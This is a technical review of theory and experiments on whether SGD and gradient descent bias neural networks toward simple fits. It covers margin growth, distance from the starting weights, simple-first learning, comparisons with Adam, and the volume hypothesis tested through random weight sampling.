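Theory and experiment suggest three ways gradient descent could steer a network towards a simple fit. It could keep enlarging the normalised margin after the network has fitted its data, stay close to the starting weights, or learn simple patterns before complicated ones. In each case the labels would affect the complexity of the result, because some labels can be fitted with larger margins, smaller changes to the weights or simpler patterns than others. These results supply part of the analysis of SGD that Bartlett and colleagues found missing in 2017, but the theorems hold only under conditions that ordinary networks do not meet.

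### Margin growth in linear classifiers

When a linear classifier can separate its two classes, gradient descent makes its weights grow without limit. Soudry and colleagues also proved which direction they take. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than ln ln t, so the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ. The shortest vector with margins of at least 1 also has the largest margin for its length. Gradient descent therefore approaches the boundary that a support vector machine would choose, although its loss has no term for the margin.

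The result holds from any starting weights, for any step size below a fixed limit, and for smooth losses with an exponential tail, including cross-entropy. Under the exponential loss e^(−m), an example with margin m affects the next step in proportion to e^(−m), so an example with a margin of 1 has about 2.7 times the effect of one with a margin of 2. Once the weights are ten times as large, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary therefore dominate the updates, which push the boundary away from them.

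Gradient descent approaches the largest possible margin very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the gap between the current margin and the largest one falls only as 1/ln t. Halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example going from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and momentum, although their theorem does not cover such a network.

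| Epoch | Weight norm | Training error | Error on held-out images | Loss on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The held-out loss more than doubled while the error fell. Growing weights make the network more confident about every image, including those it gets wrong, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily.

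The theorem applies to random labels as well as true ones, if the classifier can separate the inputs by label. Gradient descent then approaches the largest margin that each set of labels allows. Complexity would track difficulty if true labels allowed larger margins than random ones, and whether they do depends on the inputs. If n inputs of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, every labelling has the same largest normalised margin, 1/√n. True labels can therefore allow a larger margin than random ones only if some inputs are not at right angles to each other.

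### Margin growth in deep networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the analysis to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks with L layers have this property if they have no biases, the constants that a unit adds to its input. Lyu and Li defined the normalised margin as the smallest margin in the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of all the weights.

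Their main theorem concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the exponential loss added up over N training examples, a total below 1 means that the network classifies every example correctly. From that point on, the quantity

ln(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L

never decreases. It is a smoothed version of the normalised margin, and lies below it by at most ln N / ‖θ‖^L, which shrinks to zero as the weights grow. The proof splits the movement of the weights into growth in length and change of direction, and shows that the smoothed margin rises whenever the direction changes. Lyu and Li proved similar results for cross-entropy.

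Lyu and Li proved that the direction of the weights can settle only at a stationary point, where no small change improves the normalised margin to first order. Any such point has the largest possible margin for a linear classifier but may not for a deep network, so a deep network's margin may stop short of its maximum even if it never falls.

The shortfall can be large even in a network with two hidden ReLU units and one output. The network has two training inputs, (0.995, 0.1) and (−0.995, 0.1), and should give a positive output for both. One unit's incoming weights start along (0, 1), with a positive outgoing weight, and the other unit's incoming weights start along (0, −1). The downward-pointing unit is inactive on both inputs, so its weights never change. The upward-pointing unit keeps its direction by symmetry, and the normalised margin approaches 0.05. If each unit pointed at one of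 the inputs instead, the normalised margin would be 0.25, five times as large.

Ordinary training also stops long before the limit. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST using SGD with a constant step size, and after 10,000 epochs the normalised margin was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and still rising. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ in the same number of epochs, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far smaller than in normal practice. Growth this slow fits the 2017 observation that normalised margin distributions stabilised during training.

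For ReLU networks, the theorems cover gradient flow but not gradient descent with finite steps, for which Lyu and Li needed a smooth activation. The theorems also exclude networks with biases, although the normalised margin rose in experiments with biases too.

### Is it the same norm?

These theorems use a different norm from spectral complexity. Lyu and Li divide the margin by a power of the length of the full weight vector or, in another version, by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm is at least as large as its spectral norm and at most √r times as large, where r is the layer's rank. For eight layers of rank 1,000, the product of the Frobenius norms can be up to 10¹² times the product of the spectral norms. Lyu and Li's normalised margin can therefore rise while the spectral version falls.

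The theorems also describe the smallest margin in the training set, whereas the 2017 plots show the whole distribution of margins. A few mislabelled or unusual images can determine the smallest margin, so it can be a poor guide to the others.

At a stationary point, however, a network cannot have idle units like the one that raised spectral complexity in the earlier two-layer example. Such a unit adds to the length of the weights without increasing any margin, so its share of that length must fall to zero. Real training may not fully remove these units, because the weights change direction slowly.

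### What changes with Adam

If gradient descent is responsible for simple fits, another training method might find different ones. Soudry and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a small artificial dataset with Adam. After two million epochs, the classifier had separated the classes but had not approached the boundary that gradient descent approaches. Adding momentum to gradient descent or using random batches did not visibly change the boundary it approached.

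Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared gradient descent with Adam on two-layer ReLU networks. In their artificial data, only two coordinates carry information about the class. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary bends around the single cluster. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate, while Adam learned a bent boundary that used both coordinates and was closer to the best one.

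The reason is that gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the coordinate with the stronger signal soon dominates. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, so the weaker coordinate has equal influence. Vasudeva and colleagues proved this difference for a simplified Adam that uses only the signs of the gradients. Their proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss. Because a linear loss lacks the exponential tail that Lyu and Li's result requires, the two results do not conflict.

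In this example the straight boundary is simple but has a small margin, which Vasudeva and colleagues describe as suboptimal. They found the same combination on an MNIST task in which a coloured patch revealed the label during training. Adam produced a more curved boundary than SGD and larger margins overall. A bias toward straight boundaries is therefore different from a bias toward large margins, and SGD can show one without the other.

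In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) also found that the scale of the random starting weights affected test accuracy more with plain SGD than with Adam. They trained nine-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and varied only that scale. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, every setting reached at least 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs left this range almost unchanged. With Adam, the range was only 4.3 percentage points.

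For linear classifiers, the starting weights eventually stop affecting the result. These networks used batch normalisation, so neither margin theorem applies to them, but the experiment shows that the starting weights can still affect the result of plain SGD after far more training than is usual. The effect depends on the training setup. With a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, the differences in test accuracy disappeared, and all the networks reached about 94%.

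### A short distance from the starting weights

If plain SGD stays close to where it starts, the distance it has to travel could itself measure complexity. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derived this distance for a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. They trained only the first layer, by gradient descent on a squared loss, from small random weights. The inputs have length 1, and the labels of the n training examples form a vector y, with entries of +1 or −1 in the two-class case. The distance between the starting and final weights is then at most

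√( yᵀ H⁻¹ y ),

plus terms that become negligible for small starting weights and a very wide network. In the simplified version of training on which the proof relies, the distance is exactly this, up to the difference between H and its value at the random start.

H is an n-by-n matrix that records how strongly learning one example changes the prediction for another. Its entries are

Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − θᵢⱼ) / 2π,

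where θᵢⱼ is the angle between inputs xᵢ and xⱼ. The fraction (π − θᵢⱼ)/2π is the probability that a randomly drawn hidden unit is active on both. Inputs that point in similar directions share most of their active units, so a weight change that raises the output for one also raises it for the other. For two training examples, the formula gives these distances.

| Angle between the inputs | H₁₂ | Distance for equal labels | Distance for opposite labels |
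|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 60° | 0.167 | 1.73 | 2.45 |
| 10° | 0.465 | 1.44 | 7.56 |

Two similar inputs are easier to fit when they have the same label than when they have opposite labels. If the inputs are orthogonal, the labels don't affect how hard they are to fit, just as they don't affect the largest margin a linear classifier can achieve.

For larger training sets, the eigenvectors of H take the place of "equal" and "opposite". Each eigenvector is a pattern of labels across the training set, and its eigenvalue λ measures how easily the network can produce that pattern. Changing the predictions by one unit along an eigenvector requires moving the weights a distance of 1/√λ. Suppose two eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1. Fitting a label vector of length 1 requires a distance of √(1/10), or about 0.32, if it lies along the first eigenvector, and √(1/0.1), or about 3.16, if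 it lies along the second. If its squared length is split equally between them, the distance is √(0.5/10 + 0.5/0.1), or about 2.25, almost all of it due to the second eigenvector.

The same eigenvalues determine how fast the network learns each pattern. A gradient step of size η multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.05, the error halves at every step for the eigenvalue 10, but takes about 138 steps to halve for the eigenvalue 0.1. Labels that require the weights to move far therefore also take a long time to fit. Arora and colleagues use this to explain why training is slower on random labels.

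They tested this on 10,000 training images from two classes of MNIST and, separately, of CIFAR. On both datasets, the eigenvalues of H fell off quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. As the share of random labels rose, the complexity measure √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) also rose, closely following the trend in test error. One can compute the measure from the inputs and labels alone, without training a network.

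With random labels, the typical distance grows with the number of examples. Every diagonal entry of H is 1/2, so its eigenvalues λ average 1/2. When the labels are random signs, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of the values 1/λ, which is at least 2n. The typical distance is therefore at least √(2n), or about 141 for 10,000 examples. Arora and colleagues proved that if the labels instead follow a linear rule β·x, the distance is at most 3‖β‖ however many examples there are. Neyshabur and colleagues expected this contrast between memorising separate facts and learning a rule.

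In the simplified training process, many sets of weights fit the labels, and gradient descent contributes by ending at the one closest to the start. The same happens in the model with two weights and the single condition w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, where gradient descent starts at zero and ends at (1/5, 2/5), a distance of 1/√5. The counterpart of H in this model is the number 1² + 2² = 5. But H itself depends on the inputs and the architecture, so gradient descent does not determine which labels can be fit by weights close to the start.

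### Where the distance result stops applying

The theorem on training speed requires the number of hidden units to grow as n⁷, where n is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, that is 10²⁸ units before counting other factors, but the experiments used 10,000. The proof assumes that the weights barely move during training. At the width used in the experiments, the formula implies that fitting random labels would move a typical hidden unit's weights by at least 1.4, while for MNIST they start with a length of about 0.28. The proof therefore cannot describe the random-label runs accurately, even though the measure ranked the tasks correctly.

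The assumption also excludes much of what trained networks do. If the weights hardly move, each hidden unit responds to nearly the same inputs after training as before, and the network learns only how to combine existing responses. The squared loss matters too, because under cross-entropy the weights keep growing, so their distance from the start does not settle at a final value.

A short distance from the starting weights also doesn't imply a low spectral complexity as Bartlett and colleagues computed it. They set the reference matrices to zero, so the measure includes the full size of the starting weights. In a sufficiently wide network like those Arora and colleagues studied, the starting weights would supply nearly all of the spectral norm, and the measure would be nearly the same for true and random labels. Using the starting weights as reference matrices would bring the correction factor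 closer to this mechanism, because it would then depend on how far the weights moved.

### Simple patterns first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) ran experiments to see whether networks learn some examples before others. They trained a multilayer perceptron for one epoch from 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When they replaced the images with noise, the error rates differed between examples only as much as chance would produce. Real data evidently contain patterns that cover some examples better than others, and the network finds these patterns early.

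Adding training examples also lengthened training much more when the inputs were noise than when they were real images, which fits the idea that networks memorise noise examples separately but learn a rule from real images.

Arpit and colleagues measured a network's complexity as the share of held-out images whose predicted label changes somewhere within a small box around the image. A high share means many images lie near a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, this share was much higher for a convolutional network trained on random labels or noise images than for one trained on real data. Unlike spectral complexity, this measure depends only on the network's predictions, so rescaling the weights or adding an idle unit cannot change it.

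Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. They measured success by mutual information, the number of bits that a prediction reveals about the correct label. If F is the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's and Y the label, then

explained part = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

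Here I(F; Y) is the information the network's prediction gives about the label, and I(F; Y | L) is the information it adds once the linear prediction is known. If this second quantity is zero, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

One task was to tell whether a CIFAR-10 image belonged to the first five classes or the last five. When the network first matched the accuracy of the linear classifier, that classifier explained 80% of the network's information about the labels. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have explained 31%. The network was therefore largely right on the same images as the linear classifier. Its accuracy later rose well above the linear classifier's, but the amount of information the linear classifier explained stayed roughly constant, even when training continued until the network fitted all its training examples.

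This evidence concerns which predictions the network learns first, not its weights. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the network's decision boundary may be very complex even when a linear classifier agrees with most of the network's predictions. They used plain SGD on two-class tasks and chose a small step size to make the early phase easier to see.

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* did not rigorously explain the order in which networks learn patterns. The 2021 paper points to deep networks without nonlinearities, which are known to learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. A similar explanation, based on the eigenvalues of H, applies to very wide ReLU networks.

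However, complexity need not rise steadily. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that when a two-layer network starts with small weights, its hidden units cluster early in training around a few directions, whose number does not depend on the network's width. On data where the label depends on whether two features agree, the bias toward simple features grew stronger later in training.

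### Which patterns count as simple?

Recent work on parity tasks suggests that "simple" here means easy for a given network to learn. In a parity task, the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If ten of 20 input bits matter, there are 184,756 possible subsets, so identifying the right one takes fewer than 18 bits of information. The rule therefore has a far shorter description than a list of thousands of labels. But changing any relevant bit reverses the label, and a group of fewer than ten input bits gives no information about it.

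Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained multilayer perceptrons and transformers on such tasks for a fixed number of steps. Parities over more bits were harder to learn. The transformers were better at ignoring noisy labels but did poorly on the more complex parities, while the perceptrons kept improving on these with more data. For transformers, adding distinct training examples could even slow learning enough to lower accuracy at the end of training.

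The order of learning therefore depends on the architecture and the length of training. The networks differed in type, size and training settings, and Paren trained them with Adam or a variant, so the results do not isolate the effect of SGD.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that networks choose between patterns as if they were compressing the training labels. The total cost of a pattern is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the extra bits that its imperfect predictions cost on each of N examples:

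total cost = description length + N × extra bits per label.

Suppose that a crude pattern takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a more accurate one takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The crude pattern gives a shorter total description below 2,250 examples, and the accurate one does above that. Marty and colleagues tested such switches on images of digits that also contained misleading colours and small watermarks. As the training set grew, the networks came to rely on different clues in the order predicted by comparing total description lengths.

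The compression account makes complexity depend on the amount of data as well as on the task, but its prediction for fully random labels is wrong. No pattern predicts these labels better than guessing, and guessing takes almost no description, so an ideal compressor would guess. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained memorised the labels instead. Compression may describe how training selects between real patterns, but it doesn't explain why the network goes on to fit noise.

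### How stopping at a fit would link complexity to difficulty

SGD could produce the link that Bartlett and colleagues proposed between complexity and task difficulty if it moved through functions of increasing complexity and stopped at one that fits every training label. A fairly simple function can fit predictable labels, so training would stop early. Because no simple function fits random labels, training on them would continue until the network was complex enough to memorise them. SGD would then return a function about as complex as the labels require, even without a term in the loss that penalises complexity.

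The explanation that SGD moves from simple to complex functions depends on where training starts. It gives no reason to expect SGD to simplify a network that is already complex. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, plain SGD that started from weights fitted to random labels ended at a poor fit of the true labels.

The explanation also depends on training having a clear end. With cross-entropy loss, the weights keep growing after the last example is classified correctly, so it can work only for measures that factor out this growth, such as the normalised margin.

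Even with true labels, some images are harder to fit than others. If fitting the last few images takes most of a network's capacity, which is consistent with the results of Graf and colleagues, the network's final complexity reflects those images more than the overall difficulty of the task.

### When the simple feature has the smaller margin

The margin and learning-order accounts can make opposite predictions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. One feature was simple, such as a coordinate that is high for one class and low for the other. For the complex features, the classes alternated in bands along a coordinate, so separating them took several cuts.

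Shah and colleagues used SGD to train a network with 2,000 hidden units on a dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. The network still separated the classes perfectly after they shuffled the values of all the complex features, but did no better than chance when they shuffled only the simple one. It had ignored every complex feature, although it was large enough to learn a classifier that used them all and had a large margin.

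A classifier that used all the features would tolerate larger changes to its inputs. If each of the 250 features separates the classes by the same gap, any two points from opposite classes are at least √250 (about 16) times that gap apart. A classifier that uses only the simple feature loses most of this separation, and a small change to one coordinate can reverse its prediction.

The pattern also appeared with real images. Shah and colleagues joined each MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, so that either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied on the digit alone, and shuffling the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later rigorously defined this bias and proved that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023).

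These results do not contradict Lyu and Li. Their theorem concerns the margin divided by the size of the weights, and a boundary with many bands may need large weights. The theorem also guarantees only a stationary point, which can leave useful features unused, as in the two-unit example. But the results show that we cannot infer a preference for simple functions from large margins, or the reverse. If SGD selects the simplest feature, the resulting network could have smaller normalised margins than a more complicated network that fits the same labels.

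### Does the randomness in SGD matter?

The theorems on margins and distance cover gradient descent on the whole training set, without the random batches that distinguish SGD. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) describes a mechanism that depends on those batches. Near a solution, steps too large for the curvature of the loss push the weights away from it. With random batches, the largest step size that avoids this also depends on whether the training examples curve the loss in the same directions.

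When a network memorises each example with its own hidden unit, the loss has a separate direction of curvature for each example, whereas many examples share the same directions when the network uses common features. Chang and Khanna found that, for the same overall curvature, the solution with common features stays stable at larger step sizes, so SGD can leave the memorising solution but remain at the one with common features.

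The stability analysis approximates the loss as quadratic around a solution, and was applied to a two-layer ReLU network with a squared loss. It identifies which solutions SGD can stay at, but not which of these SGD will reach from a random start. Stability also depends on the step size, and with small enough steps both kinds of solution are stable.

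## Is SGD responsible, or the architecture?

A training method can find simple functions without favouring them if they fill most of the space it searches. The volume hypothesis is that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of the space than those that generalise badly. If this is true, the architecture is mostly responsible, because it determines how much space each function occupies.

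In this form the hypothesis doesn't apply to random labels, because no fit of random labels generalises well. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, argue that it is better to start from simplicity. Whether a function generalises depends on data outside the training set, whereas the share of weight space that simple functions fill depends on the network and the range of its weights. A preference for simple functions then leads to good generalisation on tasks with a simple rule. This version covers both kinds of labels, since predictable labels have simple fits and random labels have none.

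### Random weights tend to compute simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) tested whether networks are biased towards simple functions before any training. The smallest network in the paper takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and returns 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ functions, almost all of which the network can express. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

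To measure complexity, they wrote out a function's 128 outputs in a fixed order and computed the Lempel–Ziv complexity of that string, which rises with the number of new patterns found when reading from left to right. A string of zeros scores low and a record of coin tosses scores high. Lempel–Ziv complexity is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general.

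The functions' frequencies closely followed a rule that gives the r-th most common function a probability of about 1/(89r), or roughly 1% for the most common one. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and no function would have turned up twice. All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, and probability also correlated with other complexity measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function.

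The pattern fits a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b do not depend on f. With a = 1, ten extra units of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about 1,000. The theory does not prove that some functions are much likelier than others. It implies only that if some are, the likely ones must be simple, so the experiment had to supply the rest.

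For larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the probability that random weights would fit 10,000 training images sorted into two groups of classes. They estimated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model equivalent to an infinitely wide network with random weights. The probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they randomised more of the labels on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

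Some of this fall in probability would happen in any architecture, because the probabilities of all 2^10,000 possible labellings add up to 1. Their average is therefore about 10^−3,010, and a typical random labelling cannot have a probability much above that. The architecture determines how far the probability of the true labels exceeds this average. The bounds on test error that Valle Pérez and colleagues derived from their estimates imply a probability of about 10^−620 for the true MNIST labels in a convolutional network, and about 10^−2,880 for the true CIFAR-10 labels. By this estimate, the probability of the true labels exceeds the average by more than 2,000 orders of magnitude for MNIST, but by only about 130 for CIFAR-10.

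### Weakening the preference for simplicity

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a network prefers simple functions. They used the same seven-input tasks and a ten-layer network with tanh units, which squash their output into a fixed range. Larger random weights make complex functions more common in tanh networks, whereas the scale of the weights barely affects which functions are common in ReLU networks.

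Random weights can be far more likely to produce a given simple function than a given complex one and still mostly produce complex functions, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If it falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at K = 100 is about a million times that at K = 0. When Mingard and colleagues drew weights with a scale of 1, the two effects nearly cancelled. At a scale of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but random weights mostly produced complex ones.

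They then trained networks with both scales of starting weights on 64 of the 128 inputs, using a variant of SGD and 1,000 random starts. On simple target functions, the network with small starting weights had much lower test error. The difference shrank as the targets grew more complex, and both networks did poorly on the most complex ones. A learner that picked uniformly at random from all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing.

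Gradient-based training therefore does not produce equally good fits from every distribution of starting weights. But changing the scale of the weights also changes where training begins, so this comparison cannot separate the network's preferences from those of SGD. A second test comes closer. Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the functions that random sampling would find, using

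P(K | training set) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m.

Here P(K) is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K, m is the number of training examples, and the error ε(K) is the share of inputs that a function of complexity K gets wrong. The second factor was averaged over the five most accurate functions found at each complexity level. A function that is wrong on 5% of inputs has about a 4% chance of fitting 64 random examples, while one that is wrong on half of them has a chance of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

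The formula contains nothing about SGD, yet it closely matched the complexity of the functions that the SGD variant found. The match held for three targets of different complexity, several training set sizes and both weight scales. Mingard and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, in which Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) found rough agreement between SGD and random sampling on many datasets and architectures.

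This is good evidence that complexity could track difficulty without SGD, at least in a small system. However, Mingard and colleagues recorded each function when the network first fitted its training data, before further training could enlarge the margins. Lempel–Ziv complexity depends only on the predicted labels, so it would not reflect a change in margins anyway. The result also may not apply to plain SGD. Valle Pérez and colleagues used Adam and an SGD variant in a similar test because plain SGD, which Bartlett and colleagues used in 2017, failed to reach zero training error.

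### Drawing weights until they fit

The most direct test replaces SGD with random guessing. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2023) introduced a method called guess and check, which draws every weight at random, keeps the network if it classifies all the training examples correctly, and otherwise tries again. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images, the paper reported test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

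The network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. It could fit every training image and still misclassify 10,000 test images, but guess and check did much better than a linear model.

The similarity between randomly drawn networks and those trained by SGD depends on how Chiang and colleagues grouped the networks. They removed the scale of the weights from each network's loss and compared only networks with similar normalised losses. In slides about the work, they explain that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most of the randomly drawn networks have higher losses. Among networks that fit their data, a low normalised loss means large normalised margins, so the grouping removes the difference in margins that the claim about SGD concerns. If SGD does better because it finds networks with large margins, that advantage will disappear when the networks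 compared have equal margins.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem. Chiang and colleagues started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which are large for this network. These weights make the output scores large, so the cross-entropy loss becomes tiny as soon as the network fits the data. SGD then almost stops while the margins are still small.

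Peleg and Hein fitted 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 by drawing weights at random, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random draws. With standard starting weights, which are scaled to suit each layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%. Random draws stayed at about the same accuracy because rescaling a layer does not change a ReLU network's predictions. The change therefore did not affect the volume of good and bad fits, so volume alone cannot explain SGD's gain of almost 13 percentage points.

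They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. SGD improved almost all of them, and they ended with about the same accuracy and normalised loss as networks trained from an ordinary random start. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, plain SGD could not repair networks that had first memorised random labels. SGD can evidently improve on a typical fit of a small dataset, but not on every fit.

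### What width and depth change

If architecture alone determined generalisation, changing the architecture should affect SGD and random draws in the same way. Peleg and Hein tested this with LeNet, a multilayer perceptron and a small residual network. For each training-set size, they collected 100 networks per method that fit the training data, and they repeated the experiment with four different training sets.

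Widening the networks improved SGD's test accuracy and enlarged its margins. Width had little effect on the accuracy of randomly drawn networks or on their probability of fitting the training data, so the gain came from SGD. Even the narrowest network had good weight settings, and SGD found them when it had 400 training images but not when it had only a few.

Chiang and colleagues reported that random draws also improve with width, but this result depends on how the network's outputs are normalised. They divided the outputs by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which can overstate the Lipschitz constant more in wider networks. Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest slope at any training or test image. When they compared networks with similar losses under this normalisation, the accuracy of random draws fell with width.

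Adding layers, by contrast, made random draws less accurate and less likely to fit the training data. SGD's accuracy fell or stayed the same. With LeNet, SGD made up for the extra depth when separating 0 from 7, an easy pair of digits, but not when separating 3 from 5 or on CIFAR-10. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from depth to the architecture and limit the finding to small training sets.

Theorems about matrix factorisation agree with them on width but not on depth. In this simplified setting, the network is a product of weight matrices, with or without nonlinearities between them, and must recover an unknown matrix from partial information. The 2025 paper *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize* proves that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and describes this as the first canonical case in which guess and check is provably inferior to gradient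 descent. It also proves that this method generalises better as the number of matrices grows.

A simple case shows why width can hurt. If two random matrices share a very large inner dimension, each entry of their product is a sum of many random terms, and the entries behave almost like independent random numbers. Fitting the known entries then doesn't help predict the others. But a product of many random matrices stretches a few directions much more than the rest, so it is close to a low-rank matrix, which helps if the unknown matrix also has low rank.

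The volume hypothesis therefore fails in wide factorisations and is better supported in deep ones. Depth had the opposite effect in LeNet. These results are compatible because the networks and tasks differ, but they rule out the general claim that depth biases random networks towards predictors that generalise.

### Larger training sets

Guess and check works only on tiny problems, because the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of training examples. A random function matches 32 two-class labels about once in 4.3 billion attempts. With ten classes, it matches 30 labels once in 10³⁰ attempts. A network biased towards the true labels needs fewer attempts, but still too many for ordinary datasets.

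Pakman and colleagues avoided blind guessing with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so that each network is one of a finite number of settings. The algorithm estimates how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It walks through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and accepts a move with probability

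min(1, g(current) / g(proposed)),

where g is the estimated number of settings with a given pair of accuracies. If the proposed pair looks a million times as common as the current one, the walk accepts the move once in a million tries. After each step, the algorithm raises its estimate for the pair it is at, which discourages it from coming back. When the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are close to the true proportions. The most common test accuracy among settings with perfect training accuracy is then what random sampling would almost certainly give.

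The table shows test accuracy in per cent for the smallest of the three convolutional networks, which has about 76,000 weights. The training sets contained equal numbers of images from ten classes.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch training | Training with random batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
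| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Across all three networks and both datasets, training with random batches beat random sampling by 17 to 27 percentage points with 30 images and by 7 to 12 points with 600. The gap narrowed mostly before 300 images. Between 300 and 600, it widened slightly in three of the six cases, though these changes were small compared with the variation between training runs. Both gradient-based methods used Adam, so the results concern gradient-based training in general and not plain SGD.

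Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used much larger training sets. In many of that study's models, typical fits generalised at least as well as those found by highly optimised SGD.

The shrinking gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because any difference in accuracy tends to shrink as both methods approach 100%. Between 30 and 600 images, the ratio of random sampling's error rate to that of full-batch training rose in all three networks on MNIST but fell in all three on Fashion-MNIST. In the smallest network on MNIST, for example, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Random sampling was still less accurate in every case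 at 600 images, and extending the method takes a lot of computing time. The slowest run took 645 hours, or almost four weeks.

Random sampling also did slightly better with wider networks in five of the six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points, whereas Peleg and Hein found that width had almost no effect. The effect of depth was mixed. Pakman and colleagues attribute these disagreements to the particular networks and datasets used.

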